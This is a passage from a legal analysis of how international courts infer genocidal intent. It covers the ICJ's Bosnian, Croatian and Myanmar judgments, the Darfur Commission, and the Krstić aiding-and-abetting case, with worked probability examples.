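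The judges also had to distinguish intent to destroy a group from intent to expel it when the same soldiers both kill and expel. They held that a claimant must show the special intent convincingly from particular circumstances, or show a general plan to destroy the group. If the claimant relies on a pattern of conduct instead, the pattern must be one that "could only point to the existence of such intent". Most later arguments are about this test. The pattern in Bosnia could also point to an intent to expel, so the argument based on it failed.

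The judges then cited the Yugoslav tribunal's record to support this conclusion, and this is the least persuasive part of their reasoning. They listed the tribunal's acquittals on genocide charges outside Srebrenica and cases in which prosecutors had dropped such charges, sometimes in exchange for guilty pleas. A prosecutor may agree to a plea bargain simply because a certain conviction is preferable to a long trial. The tribunal's own appeal judges had criticised one of the acquittals, that of Goran Jelisić, but let it stand. An acquittal also concerns only one defendant and doesn't establish what his superiors wanted.

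### Why Srebrenica was different

The UN Security Council had declared Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia, a "safe area". By July 1995 it held about forty thousand Muslims, many of them refugees from the surrounding region. The Bosnian Serb army captured it on 11 July. Over the following days the army put some 25,000 people, mostly women, children and the elderly, on buses to Muslim-held territory. It separated out the men, hunted down thousands of others who had fled through the woods, and killed more than 7,000.

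The evidence from before Srebrenica fell looked much like the evidence from elsewhere. In a July 1994 report, a Bosnian Serb commander called for making life in the enclave unbearable so that its people would leave en masse. In March 1995 the Bosnian Serb president, Radovan Karadžić, went further and issued a directive to create a situation with "no hope of further survival or life". Bosnia's lawyers asked what could be a clearer statement of genocidal intent. The judges again thought expulsion would have achieved the purpose. An order of 2 July 1995 aimed only to shrink the enclave to its urban area. The army seems to have decided to take the whole town about a week later, when it met little resistance.

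The judges dated the intent to about 12 or 13 July, following the Yugoslav tribunal, which had already convicted individuals for the massacre. The tribunal had inferred a plan to kill all the men of military age from the number and kind of units involved, their coded radio language, and the scale and unvarying method of the executions. The killers made no effort to separate soldiers from civilians. The tribunal also considered how the killings would affect a community that was losing about a fifth of its members, nearly all of them men, while the army removed everyone else. It found that the Bosnian Serb forces both knew that the community would inevitably disappear and "clearly intended" this.

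Expulsion cannot easily explain these killings. The army already held the men and had buses ready, so it could have sent the men away with their families. Serbia's alternative explanations were revenge and a war for territory. Revenge may well have motivated many of the killers, but people can intend to destroy a community out of revenge. A purely military explanation, that the army was removing future soldiers, fits badly with the killing of old men and boys.

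The survival of the women and children remains the best argument against genocidal intent, because the army held them and could have killed them. In the appeal of General Krstić, the tribunal's judges suggested that the Bosnian Serbs had spared them out of concern for international opinion. That explanation is plausible, but it is also an inference, and someone applying the "only" in the ICJ's rule very literally could have declined to find intent. In practice, the judges considered all the evidence together and asked which explanations were still believable.

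openDemocracy published a critique that called the judgment "perverse" for finding at Srebrenica an intent that was supposedly missing from three years of earlier atrocities. The critique treats the massacre as the culmination of everything that went before. It has some force, since what an army does when it has complete control over its victims may reveal what it had wanted all along. But an aim can also change, and the orders from early July suggest that this one did. A later massacre makes an earlier genocidal aim more likely without excluding the possibility that the earlier aim was expulsion.

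The judges did not hold Serbia responsible for committing genocide, even at Srebrenica. The Bosnian Serb army was not part of the Serbian state, and in July 1995 it was not dependent enough on Serbia for the judges to treat it as if it were. Bosnia also had not shown that Serbia ordered or controlled the killings. The judges rejected complicity as well, by eleven votes to four. Serbia had armed and financed the killers, but an accomplice must at least know of the principal's special intent. The killers had formed and carried out their plan within days, and there was no proof that anyone had told Belgrade.

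The International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica. Serbia's leaders must have known of the grave risk once the Bosnian Serb army had decided to take the enclave, yet they did not use their influence to try to prevent a genocide. A state that foresees a genocide can therefore breach this duty without wanting the genocide to happen, although someone else must have the special intent. Serbia had also breached its duty to punish genocide by not handing over the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić. It did not have to pay compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian pressure would have stopped the massacre.

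### The only inference that could reasonably be drawn

Croatia sued Serbia in 1999 over the war of the early 1990s. In *Application of Genocide Convention (Judgment)* (2015), the ICJ considered Croatia's complaint that the 2007 rule was too restrictive. Croatia preferred a sentence from the Yugoslav tribunal's 2012 *Tolimir* judgment, which allowed a court to infer genocidal intent if this was "the only reasonable" inference available on the evidence. Judge Kenneth Keith was not very sympathetic. In *Application of Genocide Convention (Sep. Op. Keith)* (2015), he recalled that Croatia had quoted the 2007 rule in its written reply of 2010 without questioning it.

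Serbia said that the two formulas were equivalent, and the judges agreed. They explained that reasonableness had been implicit in the 2007 judgment, since otherwise nobody could ever infer intent from conduct. To infer genocidal intent from the acts, it is necessary and sufficient that it be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" from them.

Croatia gained something from this, though not what it wanted. Under the 2007 wording, a state could try to defend itself with any logically possible explanation. Since 2015 the explanation has had to be reasonable. Because meeting the test is enough to establish intent, a claimant that rules out the reasonable alternatives does not also need a written plan or a confession.

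The judges found that the Yugoslav army and Serb forces had killed and seriously harmed Croats in several regions, and that these acts were on the Convention's list. They also found that, from August 1991, the forces followed a pattern of shelling a place, occupying it, terrorising the Croats who had stayed and then expelling them. Croatia cited seventeen factors as evidence of the aim behind this pattern. They included propaganda, the destruction of churches, and an order that Croats wear white ribbons and hang white cloths on their houses. The judges gave most weight to the scale of the attacks, the harm beyond any military need, the targeting of Croats, the number of deaths, and the number and severity of injuries.

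The judges also had some more direct evidence, an October 1991 report in which a Yugoslav army security officer said that the paramilitaries of Željko Ražnatović, known as Arkan, were "committing uncontrolled genocide" around the town of Vukovar. They gave it little weight because the officer had not explained the word or given examples. That seems right, since soldiers, like most people, use "genocide" loosely, so his use of it is poor evidence of what Arkan's men were trying to achieve.

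In the Croatian case, as in the Bosnian one, expulsion was the alternative explanation to genocidal intent, and it had strong support. The Yugoslav tribunal had found that the Serb leaders wanted an ethnically Serb territory and used violence to make others leave. At Vukovar the attackers had also wanted to punish the town for Croatia's declaration of independence. They evacuated many civilians and took some captured fighters to prison camps in Serbia instead of killing them.

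The judges then compared the number of deaths with the size of the targeted population. Croatia claimed 12,500 dead, and between 1.7 and 1.8 million Croats lived in the regions concerned:

12,500 ÷ 1,750,000 ≈ 0.7%

At Srebrenica the victims made up close to a fifth of the targeted part of the group. The comparison is fair, but it depends on how that part is defined. A claimant must show an intent to destroy a substantial part of the group, so it has a reason to define the part broadly, which makes the proportion of victims smaller. The 1.7 million people Croatia counted included many whom Serb forces never had in their power. Comparing the dead with the number of Croats in the places those forces held would have been more informative. The judges expressly declined to determine whether the forces had used their opportunities to kill in each of those places.

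They dismissed Croatia's claim by fifteen votes to two.

### Operation Storm and the Brioni transcript

Serbia had brought a counter-claim over Operation Storm, the offensive in which the Croatian army recaptured the Krajina in August 1995. Serb forces had held the region since 1991. Most of its Serbs fled, probably between 150,000 and 200,000 people. Croatian forces killed some of them on the road and others who had stayed behind, and they burnt and looted Serb houses on a large scale. The judges accepted that there had been killings and serious harm of the kinds the Convention lists.

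The counter-claim was unusual because there was a transcript of the leaders meeting. At that meeting, held on the island of Brioni on 31 July, a few days before the offensive, President Franjo Tuđman told his commanders to strike so hard that the Serbs would "to all practical purposes disappear". Serbia presented this as an announcement of genocide.

The ICJ held that the transcript did not establish genocidal intent. Tuđman had gone on to talk about making the remaining areas capitulate within days, which suggests that he was thinking of enemy forces. In the judges' view, the transcript showed at most that the leaders expected the offensive to make most of the Serb population flee and were content with that. Even if the leaders had set out to cause the flight, they would have been aiming to remove the Serbs, not to destroy them. The acts on the ground did not establish genocidal intent either,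 because their scale did not leave genocide as the only reasonable explanation. The judges rejected the counter-claim unanimously.

This passage is one of the few in which the judges considered leaders who foresaw what would happen to a group and welcomed it. It supports few conclusions about foresight in general, because the Croatian leaders expected the Serbs to flee. The case would have been much harder to decide if the transcript had shown them calmly expecting every Serb in the region to die. But the passage does show that a word such as "disappear" settles little by itself, and that judges will ask what the speaker planned to do and what he thought would happen to the people concerned.

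### The test in steps

Taken together, the two judgments give a procedure that a court could follow roughly like this:

1. **Acts.** Establish that someone committed acts on the Convention's list against members of a protected group.
2. **Direct evidence or a plan.** Look for orders, speeches or documents that show an intent to destroy the group or a substantial part of it. If they are clear enough, the court does not need the remaining steps.
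3. **Pattern.** If they are not, ask whether the acts form a pattern, considering their scale, their method, the choice of victims and the use that the perpetrators made of their opportunities.
4. **Rival explanations.** Identify what else could account for the whole pattern, such as expulsion, punishment or ordinary fighting.
5. **Elimination.** Ask of each rival whether a reasonable person could still believe it on all the evidence. If even one survives, the court may not infer genocidal intent.

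A hypothetical case shows how strict the last step is. A militia attacks a district where 50,000 members of a protected group live. It kills 3,000 of them, and the others escape. After hearing all the evidence, a judge thinks it 70% likely that the commanders wanted to destroy the community, and 30% likely that they wanted only to remove it and killed people to frighten the rest into leaving.

A judge who thinks there is a 70% chance that the perpetrators intended destruction, and a 30% chance that another explanation is true, would find genocide on the balance of probabilities, the standard Bosnia had asked for. Under the ICJ's test she may not, because an explanation with a 30% chance of being true is still reasonable. Genocidal intent can be the best explanation and still fail this test, so a judge who applies it will sometimes have to reject a claim that she believes.

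Suppose it then emerges that the commanders had ordered their men to sink every boat on the river the night before the attack. Commanders who want to destroy a community might well do this, say with a probability of 60%. Commanders who only want it gone would need the boats, so for them the judge puts the probability at 2%. The new probability of an intent to destroy is

(0.70 × 0.60) ÷ (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.02) = 0.42 ÷ 0.426 ≈ 98.6%

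and the claim would probably succeed. No court has said at what percentage an explanation stops being reasonable, and judges do not really calculate like this. But the arithmetic shows what kind of evidence helps. One fact that the rival explanation makes very unlikely can decide the case.

Repeated conduct may not help prove genocidal intent. If a militia that wants only to expel a group is as likely to burn villages as one that wants to destroy the group, then fifty burnt villages are no better evidence of intent to destroy than one. Bosnia faced this problem with the camps, whose similarity was good evidence that someone had organised them, but the organiser could have been pursuing either aim.

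The alternative intent in the example is *only* to remove the community. Commanders who wanted to destroy part of it and drive out the rest belong among the 70%. As EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) explains, the Court has since clarified in the Myanmar judgment that genocidal intent can exist alongside other aims.

A prosecution of someone like the energy minister would fail at the fourth step if it relied only on his conduct. The dam's obvious purpose explains every order he gave, and the prosecutor could not rule it out. The same is true of most large projects that make money or produce something people want, so a case against the people who run them would depend heavily on what they had said.

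### Is the test too strict?

Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, one of the two who voted for Croatia in 2015, argued in a very long dissent that the majority had set the threshold far too high. He had earlier been president of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which often deals with people who vanish in state custody. Because the state controls the evidence in such cases, that court does not leave the whole burden of proof with the families. He thought the ICJ should learn from this. He argued that because the ICJ was judging a state, it should not borrow the standards criminal courts use to convict individuals. He also gave little weight to the Yugoslav tribunal prosecutors' never having charged anyone with genocide against the Croats. He saw a pattern of destruction in the killings, torture, disappearances, expulsions and ruined monuments taken together, and he inferred genocidal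 intent from that pattern.

His point about who holds the evidence is strong, and Serbia's blacked-out minutes illustrate it. But the analogy with disappearances has limits. If police arrest a man and nobody sees him again, there are few innocent explanations, and it is fair to make the state provide one. When an army has killed some members of a group and expelled many more, a well-known alternative to genocide is that it aimed to expel the group, which is itself a grave crime. A lower standard of certainty also probably would not have changed the result for Croatia, because it helps a claimant only if destruction is the likeliest explanation, and on the tribunal's findings expulsion was likelier. The answer is less clear for parts of Bosnia.

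Srebrenica shows that genocide can be proved under the current standard. Critics also complain, as Martin reports, that the standard makes this nearly impossible, which is an exaggeration. But Srebrenica also shows how much a claimant may need. Thousands of prisoners were killed there within a few days, by a method that hardly varied, and a criminal tribunal had already spent years reconstructing how it happened.

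The ICC has had to decide whether the test applies before trial. In March 2009 its pre-trial judges issued a warrant for Omar al-Bashir over the campaign in Darfur, but a majority left out genocide because they found that genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the prosecutor's evidence. The prosecutor appealed, and on 3 February 2010 the appeal judges unanimously held that this was the wrong test for a warrant, which under the ICC's Statute requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed the crime. They explained that if the prosecutor had to exclude every other reasonable conclusion, he would in effect have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt before he could have anyone arrested.

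The appeal judges did not decide whether the evidence was good enough. They sent the question back to the pre-trial judges, who applied the lower standard in July 2010 and issued a second warrant, this time for genocide against the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples. In the militia example, the evidence available before anyone learns about the boats would probably be enough for a warrant like this one, but it would not support a conviction.

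## The Myanmar judgment and conduct with more than one aim

Governments accused of genocide often answer that they were fighting rebels. This can be true without ruling out genocide, because an army may fight rebels and try to destroy a people at the same time. Investigators of such campaigns in Darfur and later in Myanmar found similar patterns of killing, rape and burnt villages, but reached opposite conclusions about genocide.

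### The Darfur Commission

In 2003 rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, began attacking government forces. The government responded with its army and with Arab militias, the Janjaweed, who raided and burnt villages of the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples. The UN Security Council asked for a commission of inquiry, and Antonio Cassese, the first president of the Yugoslav tribunal, chaired it. In January 2005 the commissioners reported that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide.

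The commissioners admitted that several things pointed towards genocidal intent, including the scale of the atrocities, the systematic killing, displacement and rape, and the racial abuse shouted by attackers. But they gave more weight to evidence that the attackers had spared many people. At Wadi Saleh, a cluster of villages with about 11,000 Fur inhabitants, the attackers executed more than two hundred people, mostly young men whom they called rebels, and let about eight hundred others live. Survivors of the raids ended up in camps, where the government generally allowed aid agencies to bring food, water and medicine. In another village, militiamen shot a man who refused to give up his only camel but spared his brother, who had let them take two hundred camels. The commissioners concluded that the planners wanted to drive people from their homes, "primarily for purposes of counter-insurgency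 warfare". They added that individual officials might still have had genocidal intent, but that only a court could decide this.

This reasoning combines a strong argument with a much weaker one. The survivors at Wadi Saleh and the aid in the camps are evidence that the planners did not want to destroy these peoples. The counter-insurgency purpose is not evidence of this by itself, because planners who want to defeat rebels may decide that the surest way is to wipe out the people who feed and hide them. Destruction is then an intermediate goal, like the one German judges considered in Rwabukombe's case. The commissioners' conclusion may be right, but it has to rest on the evidence of whom the attackers spared.

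### Northern Rakhine in 2017

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, and the government has denied most of them citizenship. In August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked police and army posts there. Myanmar's forces responded with what they called clearance operations. The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019 with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, and the ICJ ruled on 19 November 2026. Keitner (2026), in *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, notes that the court had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide.

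The judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, they also found that more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017 and that the operations partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages. Klasfeld (2026), in *The Rewind*, adds that the judges accepted evidence that 1,834 women and girls were raped.

They examined three villages closely, Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, then looked for features common to these and several other places. Two of their findings, quoted in Green's *Genocide, in all the circumstances*, matter especially for intent. They found that Myanmar's forces "systematically shot at Rohingya as they were fleeing the clearance operations". They also found "a deliberate, organized process of destroying Rohingya villages and farmland", along with the building of new permanent structures, such as bases for the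 security forces, and the settling of other ethnic groups on the land.

In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the ICJ could draw on years of trials at the Yugoslav tribunal. No such tribunal exists for Myanmar, so the judges relied largely on two UN bodies. One, a fact-finding mission, had applied a fairly low standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe". The judges treated its findings with some caution but thought its methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to the reports of the other, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which had worked to the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

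The outcome was not certain in advance. In May 2026, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* had described two of the court's evidentiary rules, the demand for "fully conclusive" evidence and the only reasonable inference test, as designed to make findings of genocide rare. The ICJ kept both rules. Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited her colleagues to move away from the "fully conclusive" standard, but they reaffirmed it, as Marko Milanovic reported on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*.

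### The four groups of factors

The Gambia's lawyers had no written order to destroy the Rohingya. They asked the judges to infer the intent from the pattern of conduct, using indicators from the Croatian case. Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* lists these as the scale, nature and gravity of the attacks and the targeting of a protected group. In its judgment, the International Court of Justice sorted the evidence into four groups:

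- the general context, which covers discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations against the Rohingya and their forced displacement;
- the selective targeting of Rohingya people and villages, and the burning of those villages combined with the organised resettlement of other communities;
- acts that "violate the foundations" of the group, namely sexual violence and attacks on children;
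- the systematic nature and the scale of the conduct.

Some of these groups of evidence distinguish destruction from expulsion better than others. Decades of discrimination and hate speech make it hard to believe that the campaign was only a reaction to ARSA, but a government that despises a minority may simply want it to leave. Selective targeting proves that soldiers chose their victims because they were Rohingya, but this is equally true of persecution. Resettling the land looks, if anything, more like evidence of expulsion, since a state that expels people also has reason to make sure they can't come back.

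Attacks on women and children are stronger evidence of genocidal intent, because a group needs both to continue. The judges who convicted Akayesu in 1998 had already described sexual violence as a step in the destruction of the Tutsi. One of them, Navi Pillay, was The Gambia's choice of judge in the Myanmar case and voted with the majority. The Gambia also alleged that Myanmar had committed the separate genocidal act of imposing measures to prevent births, but the judges in the Myanmar case did not consider this conclusively proved.

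The numbers are less helpful to The Gambia than they look. The dead made up about 0.7% of the targeted population in the Croatian case and close to a fifth at Srebrenica. A rough version of the same calculation for northern Rakhine, using only the people who died and those who fled, is

10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 700,000) ≈ 1.4%

The true proportion could be higher, since 10,000 is a minimum, or lower, since many Rohingya stayed. Either way, it is much closer to the proportion in Croatia than to that at Srebrenica. As in the Croatian case, the best answer is that the killers could not reach everyone. Most Rohingya escaped across the border, and what soldiers did to those they caught is better evidence of their aim than how many escaped. Still, anyone who thought the proportion important in 2015 needs to explain why it should matter less here.

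### Why counter-insurgency did not explain the conduct

According to the IIMM's (2026) summary, Myanmar argued at the January 2026 hearings that its operations were legitimate counter-terrorism. The judges agreed that ARSA had attacked police and army posts. But *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that they held that much of the soldiers' conduct did not fit an aim of fighting insurgents.

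Green points to the killing of people who were running away and the replacement of everything the Rohingya had built. Neither does much to defeat an armed group, and nor does raping women or killing small children. Milanovic adds that the army already had the vast majority of the victims in its power when it killed or abused them, so it could not plausibly describe them as casualties of the fighting, whom the laws of war sometimes permit an army to endanger.

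The judges also cleared up a doubt left by the Croatian case, saying that a killing can be one of the five genocidal acts even if it was lawful under the laws of war. Whether an army obeyed those laws can still be evidence of what it intended. If soldiers warn civilians, check their targets and hold their fire when children are present, a court will more readily believe that they were after fighters. Myanmar had little evidence of such precautions.

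Myanmar's generals probably did want to defeat ARSA. The judges only had to find that this aim could not explain the whole pattern of conduct without an intent to destroy the Rohingya as well.

### The only inference but not the only intent

Under the ICJ's rule of proof, genocidal intent must be the "only" reasonable inference from a state's conduct, but the state may have had other aims too. Klamberg (2026) explains this in *The Only Reasonable Inference* and reports that the majority and the dissenters agreed on it. Until 2026 the rule was easy to misread, and a government might have argued that showing any other purpose was enough to defeat a finding of genocidal intent. Milanovic thinks the court was right to say that genocidal intent can exist alongside other aims, and finds it astonishing how much confusion there had been.

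Suppose a judge has heard all the evidence about a military campaign and forms these beliefs about what the generals wanted:

| | They wanted the group gone from the region | They did not want this |
|---|---|---|
| They wanted to destroy the group, at least in part | 95% | 1% |
| They did not want to destroy it | 3% | 1% |

She is 98% sure that the generals wanted to expel the group. Under the misreading, that would defeat the genocide claim. But she is also 96% sure that they wanted to destroy at least part of the group, because she thinks they almost certainly wanted both to kill those they could catch and to drive out the rest. To infer genocidal intent, she needs the total probability in the bottom row, where the generals did not want to destroy any part of the group, to be too small to be reasonable. How much of the top row also involves expulsion does not matter.

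Such combinations of aims are quite ordinary under the definition of genocide, because it covers an intent to destroy a group "in part". A campaign can aim to kill one part of a population and expel another. For this to be genocide, the part targeted for killing must be substantial, which is one reason judges look so closely at the number of dead.

### The joint dissent

Six judges voted against the finding of genocide: Vice-President Julia Sebutinde, Judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin and Georg Nolte, and Claus Kreß, whom Myanmar had appointed for the case. In a joint opinion, they said they had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of what happened, so they could not treat genocidal intent as the only reasonable explanation.

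Since both sides accepted that aims can coexist, the dissenters must have meant that Myanmar may have wanted only to expel or punish the Rohingya, without any genocidal intent. Klamberg suggests that courts need a method for testing such alternatives. They should ask whether the evidence supports the alternative and whether, if true, it would exclude genocidal intent.

Forced displacement easily passes the test of evidence, since more than 700,000 people became refugees and new settlements were built on the sites of their villages. Whether it excludes an intent to destroy is harder to say. Green argues that even a policy of expulsion cannot explain what the judges found. That seems right about shooting people who were already leaving, which makes little sense if the aim is to make them leave, although soldiers might do it to deter people from returning. It seems wrong about replacing the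 villages, which is what a state would do if it wanted to expel the people who lived there.

The evidence also supports collective punishment as a motive, because the operations followed ARSA's attacks and the victims were the people ARSA claimed to fight for. This motive explains the cruelty better, since someone who wants to punish a whole community may well shoot people who run, rape women and kill children. It doesn't explain the building and resettlement as well, because they look like a plan for the land rather than an outburst of revenge.

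Displacement alone does not explain the shootings, and punishment alone does not explain the resettlement. But a commander who wanted both to punish the Rohingya and to get rid of them would have had reasons for nearly everything on the list, without wanting to destroy them. A judge who rejects each explanation separately has therefore not yet rejected the two together. To do that, the majority needed evidence of acts that such a commander would have been unlikely to order. Its best evidence is that soldiers killed people they already held and attacked children, in village after village. Reasonable judges can disagree about whether this is enough, and the dissenters' position is stronger than the vote suggests.

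### Did the law change?

The dissenters accused the majority of keeping the old rules in name while, in practice, reading the word "destroy" more flexibly and becoming much more flexible about evidence. They argued that the factors the majority relied on are also typical of persecution and forcible displacement, which are crimes against humanity, so relying on them blurs the line between those crimes and genocide. Milanovic observes that the dissenters include the judges who had sat in the Bosnian and Croatian cases.

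Milanovic thinks the court interpreted genocidal intent as it had before, apart from "a bit of interpretative loosening". The one clear departure he finds from earlier rulings concerns the duty to prevent genocide. But he agrees that the judges assessed the evidence substantially more flexibly than in the past, so he thinks the dissenters' criticism has some validity as a description. He treats whether the judges *should* have been more flexible as a separate question. He thinks their approach was legitimate on the whole, but does not say that he would have decided the case the same way, and he leaves open whether Bosnia and Croatia would have won more under it.

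The change has a reasonable defence, but it explains only why the judges relied on different sources, not why a given set of facts should support a stronger conclusion about intent than it did in 2015. In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, judges who wanted to stay consistent with the Yugoslav tribunal had little room, because the tribunal had already sifted the Bosnian evidence and its prosecutors had never charged anyone with genocide against the Croats. In the Myanmar case, the judges had to assess the facts more or less for themselves. Myanmar had also failed to cooperate, which the judgment addresses in a separate part, and a government that withholds evidence has weak grounds for objecting when judges draw inferences.

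Cohen and Shany share the dissenters' worry about blurring the line between genocide and other crimes, and they doubt that the new approach will necessarily strengthen the protection the Genocide Convention offers. A broader definition of genocide covers more victims, but a finding of genocide helps them only if governments accept it, and a government can more easily reject a finding when the court is divided. Myanmar's military rulers have already rejected the judgment as unfair and pointed out that only nine of the fifteen judges supported it. Under the dissenters' approach, however, a state could make genocide almost impossible to prove by expelling most of the people it did not kill.

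### Purpose and knowledge in the Myanmar case

The majority did not replace the purpose-based reading with a knowledge-based one. Neither party had asked it to, but Ireland, an intervening state, had disputed the need for an aim. Deen-Racsmány wrote before the judgment that no intervening state had challenged the requirement to "seek" a group's physical or biological destruction. She was right that none had disputed the kind of destruction required, but she overlooked Ireland's challenge to the need to seek it. According to Milanovic, the majority's discussion of the definition mostly restates orthodox positions. The orthodox position on intent is that the perpetrator must aim at the group's destruction.

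Some judges were dissatisfied with the orthodox view, and Milanovic reports that part of the disagreement concerned what genocidal intent is, especially when a state is accused. Myanmar had raised a related issue at the hearings. Its lawyers said that the ICJ should use the case law of criminal tribunals with discernment and not automatically, since those tribunals judge individuals. Ireland had used the same distinction between states and individuals to argue for a looser standard, while Myanmar was trying to weaken precedents that The Gambia relied on. The judges attached eleven separate opinions to the judgment, but anything they wrote there about the mental element is not the rule the court applied.

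Kreß was the judge with the best-known academic views on the question. In 2005 he had published an article about the Darfur commission and genocidal intent. His vote for Myanmar is consistent with his theory, even though the theory would make more people guilty of genocide. It relaxes the intent requirement only for subordinates, normally in a campaign that itself aims at destruction, and the joint dissent found that aim unproven.

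### When another aim excludes genocidal intent

Whether a second aim is a defence depends on how it relates to the destruction, and much less on how important it was to the people who had it. A counter-insurgency campaign can stand in at least four relations to the destruction of a people:

| What the generals do | How the destruction relates to defeating the rebels | Intent on the purpose-based reading? | Intent on the knowledge-based reading? |
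|---|---|---|---|
| They wipe out a people so that the rebels have nobody to hide them | It is the means | Yes | Yes |
| They fight the rebels, and use the war as an opportunity to get rid of a people they hate | It is a separate aim | Yes | Yes |
| They clear the forest that shelters the rebels, certain that the people who live from it will die out | It is a foreseen result | No | Yes, on the broader versions |
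| They burn a few villages to frighten the rest of the people into informing on the rebels | It would defeat the plan | No | No |

The Myanmar clarification concerns the cases in which the generals want the destruction, whether as a means or for its own sake. In those cases, wanting to defeat the rebels is compatible with genocidal intent, so proof that the generals wanted to defeat them does not show whether they also had that intent. In the case of the informers, the plan needs a living population, so it normally excludes an intent to destroy the group. A court would still have to check how many villages the generals were prepared to sacrifice, because they could intend to destroy half of a people while needing the rest alive.

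The forest is the difficult case because clearing it is compatible with the people's destruction, and the generals are certain that the destruction will follow. But they do not want it, and would be just as satisfied if the people moved away and prospered. Ambos, whose *Genocide after Myanmar* (2026) covers the procedure and substance of the new judgment, distinguished wanting destruction from foreseeing it in 2009, with his example of an occupied region. On the purpose-based reading, then, having another aim is no defence if the accused also wished to destroy the group, but it is a complete defence if they only foresaw the destruction.

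The meaning of "intent" therefore also determines which rival explanations a court has to rule out. If intent requires an aim, the prosecutor in the forest case has to rule out the possibility that the generals only foresaw the result. If knowledge is enough, she doesn't have to, because foreseeing the result would also count as genocidal intent. The same would be true of a commander in Rakhine who wanted only to punish the Rohingya but was certain that their community there would not survive it. Under the purpose-based reading, his state of mind would be one of the dissenters' reasonable alternatives to genocidal intent, while under a broad knowledge-based reading he would be guilty of genocide.

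A court that handles evidence flexibly may therefore convict some of the same people as a court that accepts knowledge as sufficient, without changing the definition. But flexibility helps only when the facts are consistent with a hidden aim. It would not help convict the energy minister who floods the valley, since he treats nobody the way Myanmar's soldiers treated the people they caught.

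## Liability of those who know of another person's aim

The purpose-based reading applies to those who commit genocide, but the tribunals have mostly required only that those who assist know of the perpetrators' aim. The leading case concerns a Bosnian Serb general.

### What Krstić knew

Radislav Krstić was chief of staff of the Drina Corps, the part of the Bosnian Serb army responsible for the Srebrenica area, and became its commander as the massacre was beginning. In 2001 the Yugoslav tribunal's trial judges convicted him of genocide. They sentenced him to 46 years, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. The judges reasoned that once he knew of the killings and his corps was taking part in them, he must have shared the intent behind them.

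The ICTY (2004) appeal judges rejected this inference. Some of the strongest evidence was an intercepted call of 15 July 1995, in which Colonel Beara, who was closely involved in the killings, urgently asked Krstić for men to help distribute "3,500 parcels", which the trial judges took as code for captured Muslims. Krstić swore at him, complained that he would get the blame, and said he would see what he could do. The appeal judges thought this showed at most that Krstić knew what was happening. They also found no reasonable basis for the finding that he then sent soldiers to help with the shootings.

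Other evidence suggested that he wanted only to remove the Muslims from Srebrenica. He had ordered that the civilians on the buses must not be harmed, and had told a witness that the army should let the column of fleeing men pass. Some of his superiors also wanted the Muslims out, but as a step towards destroying the community. He and these superiors could therefore use the same convoy of buses with different intentions, much as the minister and the mining director could build identical dams.

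But Krstić knew by 15 July that some members of the army's Main Staff had genocidal intent. He also knew that they could not carry out the executions without his corps, and he let them use it. Its trucks took prisoners to be shot, its military police guarded them, and its excavators helped bury them. The appeal judges convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide instead, and reduced his sentence to 35 years.

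IWPR reported harsh criticism of this part of the judgment, and one of the appeal judges, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, thought that Krstić had done much more than aid and abet. On the purpose-based reading, however, the majority had the better argument, because Krstić's own plan would not have failed if the prisoners had escaped. Letting the killers use his troops for days shows that he tolerated the killings, but not that he had the killers' aim.

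### The elements of aiding and abetting

A prosecutor who follows *Krstić* has to prove three things:

1. **A principal offence.** Someone committed a genocidal act with special intent.
2. **Substantial assistance.** The accused made a substantial contribution to that crime.
3. **Knowledge.** The accused knew that he was assisting, and knew of the principal's special intent.

The prosecutor does not have to put the principal on trial, or even name him. The judges in Krstić's case found that some members of the Main Staff had genocidal intent, but never said which ones.

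In a 1998 passage that Ambos quotes, the Akayesu judges called complicity "borrowed criminality". The helper's act is criminal only because of the principal's crime, so the helper does not need to have the genocidal aim himself, but he is not guilty if no principal has it.

National laws differ on whether a helper must share the principal's intent or only know of it. The ICTY found that knowledge is enough in France, Germany, Switzerland, England, Canada and Australia, but according to a survey it cited, most American jurisdictions require the helper to share the intent. An employee of a Californian company might therefore have a defence in California that she would not have in England.

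Courts also disagree about how much the helper must know. The Rwanda tribunal sometimes found it enough that the helper "had reason to know" of the principal's intent. In *Prosecutor v. Taylor*, a former Liberian president's case at the Special Court for Sierra Leone, lawyers arguing for a standard of substantial likelihood quoted another tribunal's example of someone who gives a gun to a well-known thug, knowing that the thug is at least reasonably likely to use it. A Dutch appeal court was willing to accept *dolus eventualis* as sufficient in the case of Frans van Anraat, a businessman who had sold chemicals to Saddam Hussein's government. According to Ambos, this made no difference, because van Anraat did not have enough information to infer that his customers had genocidal intent.

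### Genocide as a foreseeable result of another plan

The Yugoslav tribunal also developed the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, under which people who carry out a criminal plan together are responsible for each other's crimes. Its extended form covers crimes outside the plan if they were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it and the accused willingly took that risk.

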